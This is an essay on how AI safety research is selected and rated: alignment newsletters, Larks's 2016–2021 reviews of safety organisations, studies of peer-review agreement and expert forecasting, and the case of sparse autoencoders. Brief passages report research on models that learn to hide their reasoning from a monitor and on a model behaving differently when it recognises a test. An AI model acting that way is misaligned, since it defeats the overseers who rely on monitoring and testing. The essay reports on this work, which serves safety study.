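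The May and June 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* has a paper of the month and six groups of highlights. Gasteiger states weaknesses more freely than Shah did. One paper reports that models trained on documents about a monitor learn to hide their reasoning from it, and he points out that the headline results rely on documents that spelled out how to avoid the monitor. But he mixes such remarks into the summary, so readers can't always tell his reservations from the authors' own. The paper of the month came from Anthropic, his employer. He prints an organisation's name beside most papers, so readers who know where he works can take that into account. He doesn't list the papers he considered and left out.

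*The Guardrail* is a website that uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to sift new arXiv papers every day. A weekly email lists ten of them, ranked by significance and novelty. For the week of 13 to 19 April 2026, the site reports reviewing 1,215 papers (The Guardrail, 2026), so fewer than 1% made the list. The code is public, and subscribers know how many papers were considered, which Shah's subscribers did not. The top-ranked paper that week was about attacks by malicious services that sit between users and language models. This is a security topic, and the 2025 Shallow Review excluded security. An alignment researcher might well have preferred one of the other 1,205 papers, but the email gives reasons only for the ten it lists.

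## What Larks's annual reviews of organisations show about rating research

Shah asked readers not to treat his newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's work, but donors need evaluations. From 2016 to 2021 Larks, a pseudonymous writer with a background in institutional investment, tried to provide them in annual reviews, where he judged each AI safety organisation's output against its spending. He compared the job to that of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, or of an analyst who assesses companies for investors. Shah called the 2020 review a "stark demonstration" of how much work his newsletter didn't cover.

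In his first review, Larks pointed out that nobody can directly measure how much a paper reduces the risk from AI, whereas GiveWell can estimate years of life gained and an analyst can look at profits. He asked instead how much insight a paper added, and whether researchers who didn't care about safety would have written it anyway. A year later he admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and continued to weigh output against resources subjectively. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* praises him for trying to draw conclusions for donors, because that is much harder than summarising a year's research.

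### How the 2021 review worked

The last review covers work from December 2020 to November 2021. Larks emailed the organisations a few simple questions but relied mostly on public documents, because readers can check them and because he thought inside information always favours the people one knows socially. He therefore missed whatever researchers discussed only in private.

In the review, Larks gave most papers a paragraph and a tag such as "#Interpretability". He usually credited a paper to its first author's organisation. He came closest to grading papers when he called five of them excellent, using the same words each time.

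He also set out his general views in a separate section. He valued technical papers above strategic ones, gave no credit for making advanced AI more widely available, and had a mild preference for organisations outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Readers who disagree with these views can adjust for them. For example, a donor who values strategy papers more than Larks does can raise his estimate of the organisations that write them.

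For finances, Larks used a simple formula:

years of reserves = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's planned budget

These were his approximate figures for six organisations:

| Organisation | Planned budget for 2022 | Cash and pledges | Years of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $1.75 million | $11 million | 6.2 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $6 million | $30 million | 5.2 |
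| Ought | $2 million | $3.8 million | 1.9 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $350,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $2 million | $2.4 million | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts | $650,000 | $340,000 | 0.5 |

Larks treated the last column as a rough measure of urgency. He was sceptical of charities that said they needed much more than 18 months of reserves, though his cut-off in 2018 had been a year. The arithmetic is easy to check, but choosing the cut-off requires a judgment about how much security a charity should have.

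Before publishing, Larks sent drafts of the relevant entries to 22 named organisations. He also asked each one he contacted which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, won easily. Larks warned that the question favoured well-known, socially central groups and that some respondents might have hoped for a grant from the fund. He thought most of the answers were honest, but he didn't publish them individually, so readers can't check for either bias.

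### From papers to finances at CHAI

Larks's entry for CHAI is incomplete because its researchers published far more than he could cover. He discussed the twelve pieces that interested him most, and noted that this understated CHAI's output compared with that of a small organisation whose single report would have been covered. The selection also skews the comparison with CHAI's budget, which paid for the papers he left out too.

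One of the twelve is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about *N* things, but a robot's instructions mention only *M* of them. Because resources are limited, the robot best fulfils its instructions by sacrificing the other *N* − *M*. For example, a household robot scored only on clean floors and full cupboards might let the houseplants die. In a paragraph that anyone can compare with the paper, Larks described the model and two proposed remedies, limiting the robot's impact or continuing to give it new instructions. He pointed out that both require people to know what the instructions left out.

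Larks's comments on an essay by Andrew Critch are much more a matter of opinion. Critch described futures in which competition forces companies with otherwise well-behaved AI systems to sacrifice safety, until humanity dies out. Larks answered with the textbook economic argument that perfect competition is good for consumers, and added that a company under that much pressure could not afford to fortify itself against humanity or antagonise its richest customers. A defender of Critch might reply that this protects people only as long as companies need human customers. Readers can weigh the two positions because Larks wrote down his reasons. In another entry, on a method for training agents with less human feedback, he said that he hadn't quite followed one part.

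Larks covered CHAI's finances after its papers. CHAI had spent $1.25 million in 2021, well below plan because of the pandemic, and had enough money for about six years, or closer to five if it grew. Larks praised its links with mainstream academics but called none of the twelve pieces excellent.

Larks ended the entry without giving a cost-effectiveness figure, a rank or advice on whether to donate. A reader might infer from the large reserves that CHAI didn't urgently need money, but could not work out how Larks had weighed the research described in twelve paragraphs against $1.25 million.

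Another difficulty is that a donor who looks only at an organisation's papers can miss the main reason to fund it. Ought may be an example. It was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and the one paper in its entry, a benchmark built from real-world tasks, got the tag "#Capabilities". One of Ought's founders replied below the review that Elicit was a test of an alignment idea. Training AI to break a large task into small steps might be safer than training it only on the final result, and Elicit was meant to test whether the safer approach could keep up with the other.

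### Why Larks trusted past output

Larks thought that many funders looked for brilliant people and backed them. He saw merit in this but worried that it gave too much money to persuasive talkers and to the funders' friends. He preferred to look at what an organisation had already done.

He admitted that this favoured mature organisations over new ones, whose value lies in the future. He suggested that people who know the founders well should fund the early years, and less expert donors should join once there are results to judge. Start-ups raise money in a similar order before going public. But this arrangement makes new organisations depend on personal connections, which Larks distrusted, and he thought that even well-connected funders should give more weight to results.

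Anthropic's entry shows how little Larks could conclude about a new organisation using his method. The company was founded in 2021, and its first publication missed the review period by one day. Larks postponed discussing the publication until the following year's review, but he never wrote that review.

The method worked better for secret research. Larks found it awkward that MIRI didn't publish by default. He thought publishing some results might be dangerous, but that donors who accept "trust me, it's very important and has to be secret" are easy to exploit. He gave MIRI little credit for work he couldn't see. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down. Larks therefore had no need to revise his opinion, but he would have been just as sceptical if the secret work had been going well.

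Larks also used results to judge funders. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, had been paying for PhD students in AI. Larks looked through the publications of the 2018 and 2019 intakes and found that over half of the students had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021. Only two had co-written a paper he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy replied that part of the aim was to build a community, but Larks saw little evidence that the students worked together. Larks decided which papers were highly relevant, but another reviewer could repeat the count for the same students.

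### Conflicts of interest and the coded decision

In 2016 Larks criticised Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI over the close personal ties it disclosed, including shared housing. By 2021 he had many conflicts of his own, and another ethical obligation prevented him from listing them all. He told readers to assume he might be conflicted about every organisation in the review. This warning was honest, but it gave readers no way to decide which entries to trust less.

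Larks also wrote his donation decision in a simple code that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and urged readers to reach their own conclusions first. This is an easy way to guard against an information cascade, since readers who decide before decoding the passage can't be copying him.

In the decoded passage, Larks says that he was giving to the Long-Term Future Fund and that BERI, which supports university research groups, would probably have been his second choice. Many of the organisations he thought did the best research were companies or already had enough money, and others disclosed too little for him to judge. Based on reserves alone, he would have ranked AI Impacts ahead of BERI.

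This choice fits poorly with a review based mainly on public documents. Larks had complained at length that the fund told donors less than before. The total on its website was out of date by about eight months, 55 grants and $3.5 million. He still donated, partly because he found what the fund had shown him privately adequate, though readers had to take his word for that. After six years of comparing organisations himself, he was also leaving the next set of choices to the fund's managers, who included Hubinger.

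Larks had not generally checked the proofs in the papers and trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly, according to a note to the review. As a non-expert, he found essays easier to evaluate than technical papers, so his judgment was less reliable on the technical papers, which he thought were much more valuable.

### What Larks left out

A commenter asked why neither the 2020 nor the 2021 review mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn about a world too complex for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. MIRI had named the theory among its most interesting public work of 2020.

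Larks replied in *All of Larks's Comments + Replies*, explaining how his filters had missed it. He had prioritised posts by named organisations, but Diffractor, who co-wrote the theory, listed no affiliation. Larks had not seen the posts on any institution's research page, and no institution he contacted had mentioned them. None of the posts ranked high enough in readers' votes on the Alignment Forum in 2021 to pass his filters. He conceded that the work did seem to be affiliated with MIRI and said he might add it later.

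Larks had used more filters than his readers knew about, and work not claimed by any institution would fail most of them. If he had published the filters with the review, someone could have predicted that he would miss pseudonymous authors. Showing drafts to the 22 organisations didn't solve the problem either, even though MIRI was one of them.

Larks deliberately left out some of his opinions. He thought the field's growth had produced a lot of poor work, including many papers that amounted to "just use ML to learn ethics", and that peer review was bad at stopping it. Most researchers ignore such papers, which is easy and offends nobody. Larks argued that ignoring them can harm a field's reputation, use up scarce funding and force every reader to discover the same flaws alone. He had several times seen people he respected take seriously work he considered pointless. Others he respected had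 argued persuasively that work he admired was very bad, and he had learned their opinion only by chance.

Even so, Larks mostly kept to the custom, because he disliked conflict and didn't want to be the only one to break it. He did criticise some papers, but most of his sharper remarks were about policy, ethics and present-day uses of AI. When he summarised a technical paper without comment, a donor couldn't tell whether he thought it sound, hadn't understood it well enough to judge, or was being polite.

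### Why the reviews stopped

After six reviews, Larks announced in *Larks's Quick takes* (2022) that he intended to stop. The work took a lot of time, he now had many conflicts of interest, and large donors funded the field much better than when he began.

The last reason was, in effect, that small donors no longer needed Larks. If they gave to an organisation that large funders already supported, those funders could give less. If the large funders had turned an organisation down, a small donor who backed it was probably making a mistake. And if an organisation was too small for the large funders to have heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help either.

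This assumes that the large funders are usually right and will keep paying. Larks named two of them, Open Philanthropy and the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed less than three months later. Nuño Sempere, who had evaluated several of the same organisations, suggested in reply that the large funders might read the review and change their minds. He also suggested hiring a research assistant, which Larks had considered in 2021, when he was spending more of his time collecting scattered information and less on analysis.

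Larks later described the reviews as "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and said he had never known how many people they helped. They got plenty of votes on the forum, but so did posts that took far less effort. Some donors told him the reviews had been useful, sometimes years afterwards and usually without saying how much. He learned long afterwards that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned them, but knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result. Shah also had little feedback on his newsletter, but Larks's position was worse because a donor who follows a bad rating may never find out it was wrong, while readers can find an error in a summary by checking the paper.

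### Public ratings in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has fully replaced Larks's reviews. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of what donations to AI safety charities achieve. One person simply answered no, and another said donors disagree too deeply for one set of numbers and suggested estimating what an extra million dollars would do under a stated set of assumptions about the future. In the same discussion, someone from Longview Philanthropy said it does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but its advice is for donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

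A writer at Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, spent about 20 hours trying to fill the gap. *GiveWell for AI Safety* lists thirteen nonprofits that work on making very advanced AI safe, six of which were publicly seeking donations. The writer couldn't rank the six, or work out why Open Philanthropy had funded one of the thirteen and not others. Donors who follow Larks's argument for stopping and defer to large funders may get a decision without the reasons for it.

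The closest successor to Larks's reviews is *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants (Mowshowitz, 2025). It covers many kinds of organisation, including those doing technical alignment research. Mowshowitz places each in one of three levels of confidence and estimates roughly how much money it could use. Unlike Larks in 2021, he names conflicts of interest beside the entries they affect. He lists his ties to his top choice, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, but he also rates his own organisation "high". He leaves poor choices "silently not listed", along with groups that he had never heard of or that asked him to remove them, so donors can infer almost nothing from an organisation's absence.

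In December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that he had not had time to update the list. Another donor, Dickens, also publishes short reviews of organisations in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), but concentrates on policy and advocacy.

More donors may soon want this kind of help. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Some new projects pay evaluators, which neither Larks nor his readers had arranged. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, gives evaluators 2% of the money that donors let them allocate. Donors can see evaluators' records and can read almost all the evaluations before committing any money. Grantmaking.ai's stated plans are more open still. *We're building Grantmaking.ai*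 invites reviewers to make their opinions visible and build a public track record, starting with a $1 million round of grants.

A track record requires results to compare with the ratings. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* proposes a result that would suit most AI safety projects. Forecasters estimate the chance that by the end of 2028 a named outsider will have done something costly on the basis of a project's work, and that public records will show it. Readers will be able to see which forecasts were right, which was never possible with Larks's ratings. But the measure favours work that influential people take up, so even a good theory by a pseudonymous author without an institution would probably do badly on it.

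## How well experts tell promising research from dead ends

Defenders of expert review think experienced alignment researchers can often recognise promising work before the results are in, but critics doubt this. Hardly anyone has checked how many of the picks in old alignment reviews turned out well, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions were wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

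Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases, worked out which signs they were using, and built a training course for new nurses. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So an expert can be right without being able to explain why, as Polanyi thought, but someone else may still be able to write down part of what the expert knows.

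Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts from highly educated, experienced experts and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, because large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast.

Alignment reviewers make judgments at both extremes and in between:

| Judgment | When the reviewer learns the answer |
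|---|---|
| Will this result survive a comparison with a stronger baseline? | Days or weeks later, if someone runs the experiment |
| Which of two defences against jailbreaks will do better on a set of benchmarks? | Weeks or months later |
| Will researchers still be using this method in five years? | Years later, and the review may have influenced the answer |
| Will this agenda help to align far more capable systems? | Perhaps when such systems exist, perhaps never |

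A researcher who has watched dozens of clever techniques lose to a simple baseline could become good at guessing which one will lose next. That skill may not carry over to judging a research agenda's long-term prospects. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and they consider it the norm among professionals. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Readers can also misjudge those limits if they trust a reviewer's view of an agenda's long-term prospects because the reviewer is good at finding bugs.

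Judging which methods will last is also difficult because a reviewer's prediction can affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and his hunches came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients. Similarly, an influential reviewer who calls an agenda promising may attract new researchers and money to it, and the resulting papers will then seem to confirm the judgment.

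### How often reviewers agree

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's organisers in 2014 and look back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In that experiment, the reviewers did not know that another committee was judging the same paper.

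| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if they had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | About 50% | About 51% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Some of these papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers involved, the reviewers said in 48% of their answers that the paper could have been either accepted or rejected.

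The committees had even more trouble agreeing on the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced about one. A newsletter writer who picks highlights from decent papers does much the same job and usually works alone.

The 2021 organisers also asked authors to estimate the chance that their own submissions would be accepted. The median estimate was about 70%, but the true rate was about 26%. This is stronger evidence that authors overrate their work than Navaie's small sample. Outsiders may not be much more reliable, though, because even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

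Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate where the disagreement came from. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

Reviewer leniency mattered least. With it removed, the quality reviewers agreed on and their personal opinions each explained about half of the remaining variation. Someone who reads a single review can't separate the two.

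In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published a study that simulated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent about how many weaknesses made for a bad score, but the reviewers differed widely from one another.

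*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) explains why Pier's study doesn't prove that grant review is arbitrary, though people have cited it as proof. All 25 applications in the study had already won funding, so they came from roughly the top 18%. Two teachers can agree well about a whole class's essays and still disagree completely about the order of the best three. Erosheva and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, in two sets of grant reviews that included both weak and strong applications. It was above 0.6 in both, on a scale from 0 (no agreement beyond chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

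In the largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found similar average reliabilities, between 0.50 and 0.65. They had predicted that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject would agree more than general panel members, but these specialists agreed slightly less. Only about 3% of the disagreement came from stable habits, such as one reviewer being harsher than another. If reviews of alignment research are similar, adjusting for a reviewer's general harshness will remove very little of the error.

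Reviewers seem to agree more about bad work than good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones, whatever their expertise. But chance agreement probably explains much of this gap. If two reviewers each approved a quarter of the applications at random, each would, on average, reject 75% of the applications the other rejected but approve only 25% of those the other approved.

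### What follows from disagreement

Suppose two reviewers each sort 100 agendas into promising ones and dead ends, and disagree about 40 of them. In each of those 40 cases exactly one reviewer is wrong, so they have made at least 40 mistakes in 200 judgments, and their average accuracy is at most 80%. In general:

average accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of disagreements ÷ 2)

For the NeurIPS committees of 2021, the limit on average accuracy is 88.5%, but an individual reviewer could be more accurate than that. When two reviewers disagree about 40 of 100 agendas, one may have been right about all 100 while the other made all 40 mistakes. Disagreement therefore shows that readers can't trust every reviewer equally, but it doesn't show that no reviewer is good or help readers find the good one.

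Reviewers can agree without being accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers based on the number of references.

The formula also assumes both reviewers are answering the same question, and they may not be. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates a researcher's assessment of a proposal from how much the researcher values each of its qualities. Its system scores proposals on six criteria, including novelty, depth and generality. From 15 comparisons per person, it then learns how much weight each researcher gives each criterion and when they depart from those weights. The seven participants were researchers in quantum algorithms. Some made opposite choices between the same two proposals, mostly when each proposal was better on different criteria.

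Similar differences could explain why people whom Larks respected thought poorly of work he admired. If one reviewer wants a method developers can use next year and another wants a theory that will still hold for much more capable systems, they can give the same paper opposite ratings and both be right about it. A reader can tell this has happened only if both reviewers give their assessments of the paper as well as their ratings.

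### How well experts forecast results

Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, because measuring accuracy requires a right answer, which replications can provide. In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled four projects in which researchers bet on whether 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when someone repeated the study. About half did, and the betting markets predicted 73% of the results correctly. The bettors showed real but moderate skill as a group, and they could see one another's bets, so a single reviewer might do worse.

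Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared grant reviewers' scores with the later results of 137,215 projects that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations, according to *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of their paper. The reviewers had therefore noticed something in the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs. However, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reaches the conclusion in its title. Both can be true because citations vary so much between projects. The median project in Li and Agha's data had 116 citations and the standard deviation was 574, so a clear average trend can be almost useless for predicting how one project will do.

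Among papers accepted to NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to later citations (a correlation of 0.05). Among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, the correlation was weak (0.22). They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. This suggests that reviewers' warnings may deserve more trust than their recommendations. Li and Agha, however, found that NIH panels were particularly good at ranking the best proposals. One paper that NeurIPS rejected also received more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

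The closest test to an alignment reviewer's work is in Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, removed the results, and asked which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in five areas of language-model research, including alignment. Five people judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it, and most had published on the topic.

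| | Correct on the 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1, after training on 6,000 earlier pairs and with a tool for finding papers | 64.4% |

The experts' majority vote was no better than a coin toss. Wen and colleagues picked the best experts, who were right 60% of the time, after seeing who had scored best on the same pairs. If five people guessed independently on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them would get about 69% right. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of these experts had skill. The experts also didn't agree much. They sided with their own majority 75% of the time, and five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time.

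With 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%, and the model beat them by seven pairs. The pairs were also harder than average, judging by the model's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585. An alignment reviewer usually reads a finished paper with its results, which is much easier than predicting the results from a summary. Still, the second row of the first table in this section describes almost exactly this task, and the experts had no measurable skill at it, even though feedback was available. Perhaps few researchers write down a forecast before they see the results, so they never learn from the feedback.

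Older research makes the model's advantage less surprising. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts with simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in about half of the studies and the experts in only eight, largely because a formula applies weak cues consistently. Language models also need training to predict which research will succeed. None of the untrained models that Wen and colleagues tried did much better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results match or beat much larger untrained ones.

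Experts may do better in some older sciences. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), experts and models tried to tell real abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were more accurate, but the experts were more often right when they were confident, which wouldn't happen if they were only guessing. Wen and colleagues consider this task much easier than comparing two separate ideas.

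In 2026 researchers began training models directly on "scientific taste". *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high long-term impact, and measures impact by citations. Its model uses the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period to predict which has more citations. It was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for the task. The trained model also did well on papers from 2025, published after its training data ended.

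A donor could use such a model to guess which alignment papers other researchers will notice. But citations are a poor guide to importance, as Riedel and Deibel warned, and a model trained on them would have the same weakness. All these models learn from thousands of past cases with known outcomes. No such case exists for the question of which agenda will help to align systems far more capable than people, so neither models nor experts have a track record on it, and a trained model has no clear advantage over an expert.

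### Sparse autoencoders

The recent history of sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, shows how expert opinion can fare once a question is partly answered. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" drawn from thousands or millions. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. In May 2024 Anthropic used the method to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

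Informed people disagreed about sparse autoencoders in 2024. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the method its own section in an "extremely opinionated" list of favourite papers that July. DeepMind released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for others to use that summer. In August, Lewis Smith, also at DeepMind, argued that the idea behind the method, that a network's activity breaks down into separate features, might be wrong.

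About two weeks before Anthropic's May paper appeared, Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, wrote down ten predictions about what it would achieve. He later concluded that the paper had fallen short of them. Casper had long argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by whether they beat simpler methods at practical tasks.

In March 2025 a DeepMind team that included Smith, Nanda and Shah published a comparison of sparse autoencoders and linear probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes just take a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The sparse autoencoders did worse, especially on kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

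Other researchers kept using sparse autoencoders. Later in 2025 Anthropic used them to examine whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test, and in December DeepMind itself released a new set. By 2026 the method had a more modest role. It helps researchers explore a model when they don't know what they are looking for, but a probe is usually better when they do.

Casper's doubts about whether sparse autoencoders would be useful in practice held up well, and it took less than a year to find out. Enthusiasts who expected the method to beat simple baselines were wrong, at least on this task. Others valued it as a step towards a full account of how networks work, and whether they were right is still unknown and may remain so for a long time. Barez and colleagues' survey treats these as different aims, so a 2024 review that simply called sparse autoencoders "promising"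 could not be judged right or wrong today.

One case is weak evidence about experts in general, particularly one that stands out because opinion changed. A fair test would need hundreds of judgments by the same person, including forgotten ones.

### A test using the Alignment Newsletter

Shah's public spreadsheet contains such a set, since in each issue of the newsletter he highlighted a few articles and merely summarised the others. If he could recognise promising work, the highlighted papers should have held up better than the rest. A team could test this in four steps:

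1. List every research paper in the spreadsheet, with its date, its subfield and whether Shah highlighted it.
2. Pair each highlighted paper with a summarised one from the same subfield and year, whose authors were about equally well known at the time.
3. Decide in advance what counts as success. For example, a paper might succeed if someone outside the original team has used its method or confirmed its main result within five years.
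4. Have two people judge every paper by that rule without knowing which ones Shah highlighted, and compare the success rates.

If 30% of the summarised papers and 45% of the highlighted ones succeeded, the team would need about 160 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The main difficulty is that highlighting a paper brings it readers. Some researchers must have cited or built on a paper because they saw it at the top of Shah's email. The difference in success rates would therefore have two causes:

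observed difference = effect of choosing better papers + effect of extra attention

The team could look at when citations arrived. If a highlighted paper was already ahead of its partner before the issue came out, the newsletter can't have caused that lead. A sudden rise in its citations in the weeks after the issue would suggest that attention mattered. The team could also count only citations by authors unlikely to read the newsletter, such as roboticists with no links to the alignment forums. This would reduce the newsletter's influence on the count but not remove it, because those authors can still hear about a paper from the newsletter's readers.

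It would be better to measure an outcome that attention can't change. Having more readers makes a paper more likely to attract a replication attempt but doesn't affect whether its result is true, so the team could rerun the main experiment from both papers in every pair, whether or not anyone had done so before. A few years ago this would have been far too expensive, but AI agents can now do much of the work. This test would leave out theoretical papers, and it would show whether Shah chose reliable results, not whether he chose important ones.

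The writer of a current newsletter could separate the effect of their judgment from the effect of the attention a highlight brings. Each month the writer would privately mark, say, ten papers as worth highlighting, then toss a coin for each one to decide whether to highlight it or list it as an ordinary entry. Comparing the marked papers that weren't highlighted with the unmarked papers would measure the writer's judgment, since neither group would get extra attention. Comparing them with the highlighted papers would measure the effect of attention. Readers would miss about five highlights a month, though they would still see the summaries of those papers.

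Even a well-run test of Shah's choices could underestimate his skill. Every paper in the spreadsheet had already passed his first filter, so the team would be asking him to tell the good from the very good, as Pier asked the grant reviewers to do. He also didn't choose highlights for their long-term promise. The team would need the papers he rejected to find out whether he could recognise a dead end, and he kept no list of those.

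## When selection that nobody can check does harm

When Shah's newsletter had one test reader, he had as little reason to keep a list of the papers he passed over as a friend recommending ten papers would. Once nearly everyone in the field was reading it, the lack of such a list mattered much more.

Personal selection becomes a liability as more of these five conditions hold: many readers rely on one source, its choices affect funding or careers, readers can't see what the selector left out, the selector has interests at stake, and nobody challenges the selector's mistakes. The alternative is accountable selection, in which the selector discloses the criteria, candidates, interests and corrections in enough detail for readers to contest them. An expert can select this way and still rely on judgment.

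### How each condition does damage

When twenty people choose their own reading, one who misses a good paper may hear about it from another, but if they all use the same list, they all miss the papers it leaves out. Following several reviews helps less than one might expect, because reviewers borrow from one another. *Methodology* lists Gasteiger and Mowshowitz among the people whose link collections went into the 2025 Shallow Review. Borrowing was a sensible way to find more research, but a reader who sees a paper in both Gasteiger's newsletter and the Shallow Review may count one recommendation as two.

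Mistakes in selection do more harm when funding depends on them, and they can also be harder to notice. A funder who backs a weak project eventually sees its weak results, but may never learn that a rejected project was strong, because that project never happens. If a funder backs 20 of 100 proposals and 12 work out, its record looks good whether five or 50 of the other 80 would have worked. Larks could count the publications of the PhD students Open Philanthropy had funded, but there is no way to know how many papers the rejected applicants would have written with the money.

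If small donors defer to large funders, as Larks argues they should, a rejection can become final. Deferring is often sensible for a single donor, but if every donor does it, nobody is left to correct a mistaken rejection. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes something similar among transplant patients, who refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them.

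Omissions are hard to challenge because a reader can check a summary against the paper but has nothing to check when a paper is left out. In the cases that came to light, someone already knew the missing work. A commenter asked Larks about infra-Bayesianism, and Steven Byrnes noticed that his own entry had disappeared from the Shallow Review. Researchers who don't read the forums can't complain there, so the known omissions are probably a small, unrepresentative share of the total.

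Personal ties can distort even an honest reviewer's selection. Reviewers understand a colleague's paper faster than a stranger's, have heard about the experiments that were left out, and may find the result more interesting for that reason. Random misjudgments partly cancel out over a hundred papers, but a bias towards friends doesn't. This harm is difficult to prove. Larks objected in 2016 to the personal ties between Open Philanthropy and MIRI, but the ties alone don't show that Open Philanthropy misjudged MIRI.

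Finally, selectors who hear nothing about their mistakes can't learn from them, and may take the silence for approval. The made-up papers in the Shallow Review were discovered because someone from AE Studio read the company's entry. If the entry had described a group that had since disbanded, they might still be listed.

Other people can't see what a private reading list leaves out, so they don't correct it, but little depends on the list. Large grantmakers who publish neither their candidates nor their reasons pose the greatest risk, because they can easily meet all five conditions. When a newsletter is equally closed, the main harm is that its readers miss some good papers.

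### How careful people can copy a mistake

Shah worried that his newsletter might start an information cascade. Economists have shown since the early 1990s that even perfectly rational people can fall into one if they see what others chose but not why.

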